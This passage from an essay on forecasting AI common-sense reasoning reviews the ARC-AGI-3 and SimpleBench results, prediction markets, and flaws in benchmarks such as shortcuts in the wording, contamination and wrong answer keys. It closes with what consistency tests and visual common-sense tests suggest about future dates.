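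On the same site, one crowd was nearly certain AI would understand novels before 2030, and another expected Marcus to win the bet. These forecasts are compatible because Marcus could win even if he is completely wrong about novels. The film and novel tasks are among four that Marcus and Brundage thought an ordinary adult could do, and two more require the skill of a human expert. Even if AI does all six, Brundage still needs two of the remaining four, which include writing Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-level discoveries.

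*2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus also made a nearer-term prediction that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. A system could do all four of the ordinary-adult tasks without contradicting this prediction.

The ten tasks also include learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. This resembles a test of common sense that Lemire proposed in 2016, in which a program would have to pick up an unfamiliar game without instructions and play competently within minutes, perhaps at the level of a five-year-old. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, built a similar test ten years later.

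### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 game-like environments. Players receive no explanation and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Their score depends on how far they get and how many actions they use compared with people. R&D World reports that the best score among leading models was 0.50% when ARC Prize launched the benchmark.

Around May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance at 16%. The market resolves YES if the benchmark's creators find that a model matched or beat the human baseline that year. One of the 75 traders asked how AI could reach 100% with only seven months left, and another put the chance below 1%. In June, traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* saw a 52% chance of a model reaching that lower score before 2027.

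GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its best scores on the semi-private environments were 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a set-up designed for OpenAI's models. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. In the OpenAI set-up, at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

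Traders had expected that a model would probably pass 50% some time before one reached the human baseline, but a single model passed 50% and essentially reached the baseline at the same time. This was hard to predict from the scores of earlier models. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, the highest score among the older models in its comparison. Extrapolating the rise from under 1% to 30.2% would have suggested rapid progress, but hardly 99.9% with the next major release.

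### Was the 16% forecast wrong?

It is unclear how Manifold resolved the market on human scores. YES is defensible because ARC Prize says GPT-6 Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" in its use of actions. NO is defensible because the best score, 99.9%, is just below the human baseline of 100%. The case for NO is stronger if only the standard set-up counts, because the score there is 62.7%. The forecast gave YES a 16% chance, so its Brier score would be about 0.71 (0.84²) if the market resolved YES and about 0.03 (0.16²) if it resolved NO.

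In April 2026, while the market was open, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also changed the baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player who completed it. Under the old baseline, one lucky run could set a standard that nobody could reasonably match. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so good levels could make up for a bad one. One trader sold a NO position because of the new rules, although ARC Prize estimated that they raised scores by only about half a point.

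Even the new baseline is much higher than an average person's performance. People made 342 attempts at the 25 public environments and completed 145, or 42%. The median for each level excludes people who got stuck on earlier levels. A model could therefore have outperformed the average person well before it scored 100%, and some traders who bet on NO were relying on the strictness of the baseline as much as on their view of AI's abilities.

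### Is there a pattern?

The table lists the crowd forecasts with a result. The two on ARC-AGI-3 are included for comparison, though it isn't a common-sense benchmark.

| Forecast | Crowd's figure | Result | Crowd's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020 | 85% | did not happen | too fast |
| Date of matching people on SuperGLUE | 11 March 2021 | 30 December 2020 | slightly slow |
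| Best SuperGLUE score in June 2021 | 90.5 | 90.4 | almost none |
| Best QuALITY score by January 2025 | 80.6 | 69.7 | too fast |
| 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 | 52% | happened in September 2026 | no clear direction |
| Human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | 16% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on set-up | too slow, if 99.9% counts |

These forecasts don't consistently err in one direction, and the table has fewer independent results than rows. Three forecasts depend on the same SuperGLUE leaderboard, and GPT-6 Astra's results decided both forecasts about ARC-AGI-3, which leaves three roughly separate cases. Even if all three had erred in the same direction, an unbiased crowd would do that a quarter of the time by chance.

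The experts' predictions add little to this. Hinton, Hanson and Marcus aren't a fair sample of researchers, because people who make public bets tend to have strong opinions. Part of their disagreement is also about what common sense is, which can't be settled by seeing when AI passes a benchmark.

The most plausible pattern is that crowds expect too much after rapid progress and too little after a period of little progress. This fits both SuperGLUE errors, several image tests and perhaps ARC-AGI-3, where traders had seen only very low scores. It doesn't clearly explain QuALITY. Because patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the results, it needs testing on new questions.

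Forecasters can at least check how much a quiet period should change their minds. SimpleBench's record scores from o1-preview to Claude Fable 5.1 came 80 days apart on average, with nine gaps between them. The gap before Gemini 3 Pro was 166 days. But if records arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance that a given gap lasts at least that long is

e^(−166/80) ≈ 12.6%,

and the chance of at least one such gap among nine is 1 − 0.874⁹, or about 70%. A forecaster who saw five months without a record in 2025 therefore had little reason to move the expected crossing date back by much.

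## What passing the human score shows

Claude Fable 5.1 settled the forecasts about SimpleBench when it passed the human score. But it didn't show whether AI has common sense, because a program can sometimes pass a test without the ability its makers wanted to measure. Researchers had already disagreed about this over the Winograd sentences, and the critics included two people who had helped create that challenge.

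### The dispute over the Winograd result

Those two were Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Kocijan and colleagues, in their survey of the challenge, list its three goals. The questions had to require common sense and be easy for people, the answers had to be easy to grade, and a high score had to be an adequate sign of common-sense reasoning. They conclude that the challenge met the first two goals but not the third.

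One sentence in the Winograd Schema Challenge is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." People use what they know about sizes and containers to work out what "it" means, so the challenge's creators assumed that a program would need the same knowledge. But language models learned to resolve such pronouns from patterns in huge amounts of text, and you can't tell from a right answer how a program reached it.

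A model may also be able to use its knowledge for only one task. Somebody who knows that a large object won't fit in a small container can use that fact to follow a story about packing, load a van or program a robot. A model fine-tuned on pronoun questions might get the trophy sentence right and still be unable to use the same fact for any other task.

The sentences also cover only part of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues found just one schema that involves reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs, and hardly any about crafts or farming.

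In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested making programs explain their answers, but the benchmark's creators decided against it because they had no clear way to grade an explanation. Models that later chose the right answer often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

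These arguments weaken the inference from a high score to common sense, but they don't show that the systems lacked common sense. The blunders that Kocijan and colleagues cite come from systems of 2022 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026. Kocijan and colleagues also concede that a language model that solves the existing schemas would probably solve new ones on other subjects.

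### Success on one test after another

Researchers don't have to rely on a single test. If a model passes one by exploiting a flaw, they can build another without that flaw, and Zellers and colleagues argued in 2019 that common-sense benchmarks "cannot be static" for this reason. If a model keeps passing new tests, it becomes hard to attribute its success to flaws in the tests.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence of broad common sense when the tests have different flaws. Suppose a model is equally likely to have broad common sense or lack it. If it has common sense, it passes any one test 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it can still pass half the time by using shortcuts. One pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability of common sense from 50% to 64%. Five passes on tests with unrelated flaws multiply the odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19, which raises the probability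 to 95%. But if one shortcut works on all five tests, the later passes add no evidence, and the probability stays at 64% or lower.

The real tests are somewhere in between. HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa, PIQA and SimpleBench have different questions and makers, but all consist of short texts with fixed answer options.

In an early test, Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned a system based on RoBERTa on one common-sense benchmark at a time and found that it did poorly on others. The table shows three of the five benchmarks they used.

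| Tested on | Chance | Fine-tuned on the same benchmark | Fine-tuned on a different one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 83.5% | 49.0% to 61.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 75.6% | 62.8% to 70.2% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 76.9% | 49.3% to 53.1% |

When the system had trained on a different benchmark, it kept between 41% and 62% of its lead over chance on HellaSwag and less than half on Social IQa. The unfamiliar format may explain some of the loss, but much of what the system learned from fine-tuning was evidently specific to one test.

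This result applies less to recent models, which take SimpleBench without fine-tuning, so their success is better evidence of general ability than UNICORN's high score on WinoGrande was. They also do well on some different tests, such as ARC Prize's games, which come without instructions, although those don't test common sense.

Repeated success on different benchmarks makes it very unlikely that recent models only exploit the quirks of particular tests. It can't rule out weaknesses in areas that none of the tests cover, such as vision.

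### Shortcuts in the wording

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's common sense, and a forecaster needs to know which. Shortcuts make the score too high. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) examined whether high scores on the Winograd sentences and SWAG show common sense. The most detailed audit so far, from 2025, covered HellaSwag.

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, studied HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions, which many developers use because the test questions aren't public. They gave models the four endings without the opening text, or with "Lorem ipsum" filler in its place. On average, the models chose the same ending for 68% of the questions whether or not they saw the opening.

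A model may pick the right ending from the story when it sees the opening and from the ending's wording when it doesn't, so that figure doesn't mean that 68% of the questions are useless. Accuracy without the opening is more informative. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 92% with the opening and 70% without it, so it could get two thirds of its lead over chance from the endings alone. The OLMo 2 model of the same size fell from 86% to 50%. Results from Gopher had shown a similar weakness in the test in 2021.

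Length was one of the clues. Llama 3.2, a small model, got 72% of the questions right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest.

To see how shortcuts shift a forecast, suppose the wording gives away 30% of a test's answers and a model needs common sense for the other 70%. If it gets 80% of those right, its score is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%.

On a test without shortcuts, the model would need to answer 86% of the questions correctly by common sense to earn the same score. If its ability improves by one point a month, the shortcuts let it pass the human score six months earlier. Forecasters should include that effect when predicting the benchmark score and expect a later date for human-level common sense.

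### Contamination

Contamination also raises scores. If a model has memorised 20% of a test's answers and gets 80% of the other questions right, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84%. That would just pass the human score of 83.7% on SimpleBench.

Contamination affects a trend differently from a shortcut, because a shortcut is in the test from the start, whereas contamination can grow as copies of the questions spread across the web. Newer models may then have inflated scores while older ones don't, which makes the trend too steep. Contamination can also affect one company's models and not another's.

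Training sets made for fine-tuning can leak answers too. Kocijan and colleagues report that six sentences in one such set reappear almost unchanged in WSC273. These could raise a system's score by at most 2.2 points, which is about how far the best system was below the usual human score. They also found a major overlap between WSC273 and the training questions for GLUE's version of the challenge.

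Chizhov and colleagues doubt that contamination explains their HellaSwag results, because a model that had memorised the answers would usually be right, and many of the answers that stayed the same without the question's opening were wrong. This argument is persuasive for the small models. Llama 3.2 gave the same answer with and without the opening on 69% of the questions, and over a third of those answers were wrong. The argument is much less persuasive for Qwen, which was right on about 96% of the questions where its answer stayed the same.

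### Wrong answer keys

Faulty questions usually lower the score of anyone who reasons correctly. Take a test with 100 questions, of which 85 are sound, 5 have the wrong answer marked as correct, and 10 have two equally good answers but give credit for only one. Somebody who reasons perfectly gets all 85 sound questions, none of the 5 with a wrong key, and about half of the other 10. The score is

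85 + 0 + 5 = 90%.

Better reasoning can't raise a score past the limit set by mistakes in the answer key. A system that scores 95% on this test must have learned those mistakes or be using clues unrelated to the right answer.

For HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check every validation question. It disagreed with the marked answer on 3.7% of them, found at least one other ending just as good on 21.1%, and judged all four endings implausible on 4.1%. If these groups don't overlap, 71.1% of the questions are sound. A perfect reasoner who chooses between two good endings at random, and among four bad ones at random, would score

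71.1 + 21.1/2 + 4.1/4 = 82.7%.

But people scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. The most likely explanation is that Claude was too strict and that many endings it called equally good are slightly worse than the correct one. Zellers and colleagues also had people screen the questions for agreement when they built the test.

Style may explain part of the difference for models. On the questions where Claude found no good ending, Qwen still chose the ending marked correct 83% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. It may have picked the least bad ending or recognised the only one that a human wrote.

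If we count only questions with a disputed key as flawed, a perfect reasoner would score at most 96.3%, 0.7 points above the human score. After correcting for chance, an S-curve that levels off at 96.3% takes about 1.66 times as long to get from its midpoint to the human score of 95.6% as one that levels off at 100%, so a three-year wait would become about five years.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can lower the human score as well as the AI score, so they don't always delay the date when AI passes the human score. A forecaster who extends a curve of AI scores towards 100% without checking the key will still tend to predict a date that is too early.

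### A repaired HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the test. They removed questions with ungrammatical or nonsensical text, disputed answer keys, more than one good ending, or endings of very different lengths. They then dropped any question that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the opening. This left 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original set.

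Small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag and large ones scored higher, as one would expect if small models had relied on shortcuts and faulty questions had held back the large ones. Small models also scored below chance when they saw only the endings, but this is weak evidence that the shortcuts are gone. The filter had removed the questions those same models could answer from the endings, so low scores were partly guaranteed.

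Repairing a test can make models pass the human score sooner or later. A strong model might pass it sooner because fewer faulty questions lower its score, while a weaker one loses points it had earned by using cues in the wording.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

A benchmark score would be useful despite its flaws if models that did well on it also did well on other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this in August 2026. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on four kinds of test:

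- the common-sense benchmarks WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA
- a reworked version of each, including GoldenSwag and WinoWhat, which paraphrases WinoGrande
- three control tests of grammar, mathematics and logic, and advanced science
- eight other tasks that need unstated knowledge, such as understanding sarcasm, indirect requests or the order of events in a conversation

Researchers ranked the models on every test and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

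Benchmark scores clearly predicted performance on only a few of the eight tasks, including False Beliefs, which tests whether a model can track what somebody wrongly believes, and TRIP, which tests whether it can follow how objects change during a series of actions. The correlation between WinoGrande and False Beliefs scores was 0.88. For sarcasm, the result depended on how Gevers and Daelemans scored the answers. On Implicature, a test of what a speaker implies without saying it, models with higher benchmark scores sometimes did worse.

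Someone choosing a model for one of the other tasks from a common-sense leaderboard would often have chosen badly. A model's rank differed by six places on average between a benchmark and one of those tasks, and the top three models on each typically had about one model in common.

Larger models tend to do better on everything, so even a high correlation may reflect general ability. When Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and scores on the control tests, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

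Another check was more favorable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five of the model families and used it to predict scores for the sixth. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When the formula used only model size and the control tests, *R*² was about −0.28 for accuracy on False Beliefs and 0.04 on TRIP. Adding common-sense scores raised it to 0.48 and 0.45. The benchmark scores therefore provided some information that size and general ability didn't, at least for those two tasks.

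The repaired benchmarks predicted performance on other tasks no better than the originals did. Most ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals. The exception, WinoWhat, predicted scores on False Beliefs much less well than WinoGrande did, with a correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.88. Overall, benchmark and task scores were less closely correlated when the two came from the same area, such as Social IQa and a test about emotions, than when they came from different areas.

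Some of these weak results may be due to noise. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of nine percentage points. The models are also much weaker than those that passed SimpleBench's human score. Still, the study gives forecasters little reason to think that when models pass the human score on one common-sense benchmark predicts when they will match people on the next.

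### Getting it right every time

The SimpleBench score is an average of five runs, so it doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. A model could score 86.6% by getting the same 86.6% of the questions right in every run. A model with an 86.6% chance of answering each question correctly in each run would average the same score, but it would get only about 49% (0.866⁵) of the questions right in all five runs.

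Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency directly. Kelly and colleagues grouped its prompts into 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers used a prompt as a family's original only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

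The stricter measure gives a model credit for a family only if it succeeds on every variant. The top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on this measure, with an average of 85.8%. Yet each of the five got at least one answer right in every family, which suggests occasional lapses more than a complete inability to do certain tasks.

A drop of about ten points doesn't require any special difficulty with variants. If a model gets each prompt right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right

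0.96⁴ ≈ 85%

of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people. Somebody who got 83.7% of SimpleBench's questions right, with independent errors, would get four in a row right only 49% of the time. Comparing a model's consistency with a person's average would therefore be unfair to the model.

About 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues labelled only four of the 136 families as common-sense and physical reasoning, so the overall score mainly measures reliability on simple tasks. A forecaster needs a different test for common sense in pictures.

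### Common sense in pictures and videos

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a test, with 288 tasks about images and 234 about videos. A model might have to judge whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or explain why somebody in a video stops running after a bus. The answer is never simply visible, and Guo and colleagues rejected any task that could be solved by looking at a close-up of the right spot.

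Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and 522 passed three rounds of review in which every reviewer had to agree on the answer. The reviewers mainly rejected tasks that were ambiguous or only tested eyesight. Adversarial filtering, by contrast, makes models' first scores low by design.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models tested, with 53.6%, while twenty people scored 93.1%. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. Both models' scores have a margin of error of about four points, so it is unclear which is better.

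| | People | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 93.1% | 53.6% |
| Images | 94.1% | 55.6% |
| Videos | 91.9% | 51.1% |
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Space and physical objects | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social situations | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and context | 89.2% | 55.6% |

The human score is more precise than SimpleBench's, because people gave one answer to each of the 522 tasks. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about two points. Requiring reviewers to agree probably raised the human score, but that can't explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

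Doing as well as people on SimpleBench doesn't guarantee a high score here. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got only 40.8%.

Shortcuts are a much smaller problem than on HellaSwag. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6%, partly because models have to write their own answers. Kocijan and colleagues had recommended free-form answers but worried that they would be hard to grade automatically. Guo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the judge, and it agreed with judges from two other companies on more than 95% of answers. The questions are new, but the pictures and videos come from the public web, so some contamination is possible.

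It is less clear that the low scores show a lack of common sense, just as a high score doesn't prove that a model has it. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause and attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the way a person was facing. Another 41% involved missing something that the scene only implied, and about 5% involved faulty logic. A model that misjudges the width of a parking space may still correctly answer that a wide car doesn't fit in a narrow gap.

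The set-up also affects the score. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7% when it could use tools, for example to zoom in on a picture, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% with tools. On the video tasks, GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when it saw up to 500 frames instead of 10. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-6 Astra's score on working out what had happened before a scene fell by 14 points with one step up in reasoning effort. A forecasting question about this test would have to specify the tools, the number of frames and the effort setting.

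### Three targets with separate dates

A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will match people at common sense has to choose whether to measure average accuracy, consistency or visual common sense. AI has already passed the human score for average accuracy on SimpleBench, a text benchmark. Consistency and visual common sense need separate forecasts.

The error rate is a better guide to consistency than the score. Suppose a model gets 4% of simple prompts wrong and this rate halves every six months. It now gets every prompt right in about 85% of four-prompt families. To reach 95%, it needs an error rate of 1.3%, which takes ten months. To reach 99%, it needs an error rate of 0.25%, which takes two years. Its single-attempt score rises by less than four points over those two years, so a forecaster who watched only that score would see almost no progress.

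Forecasts for visual common sense are still very uncertain. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 34.5% on Guo and colleagues' test. A straight line through its score and that of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reaches the human score at the end of February 2027. A line through the scores of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reaches it in late July 2028. Both dates are probably too early if progress slows near the top, as it did on SimpleBench.

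Anyone who requires both consistency and visual common sense also has to combine the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that models will match people's consistency by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance that they will match people's visual common sense by then. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of both is 42%. If both depend on the same advances in vision, the chance could be as high as 60%. It can't be lower than 30%, however the outcomes are related.
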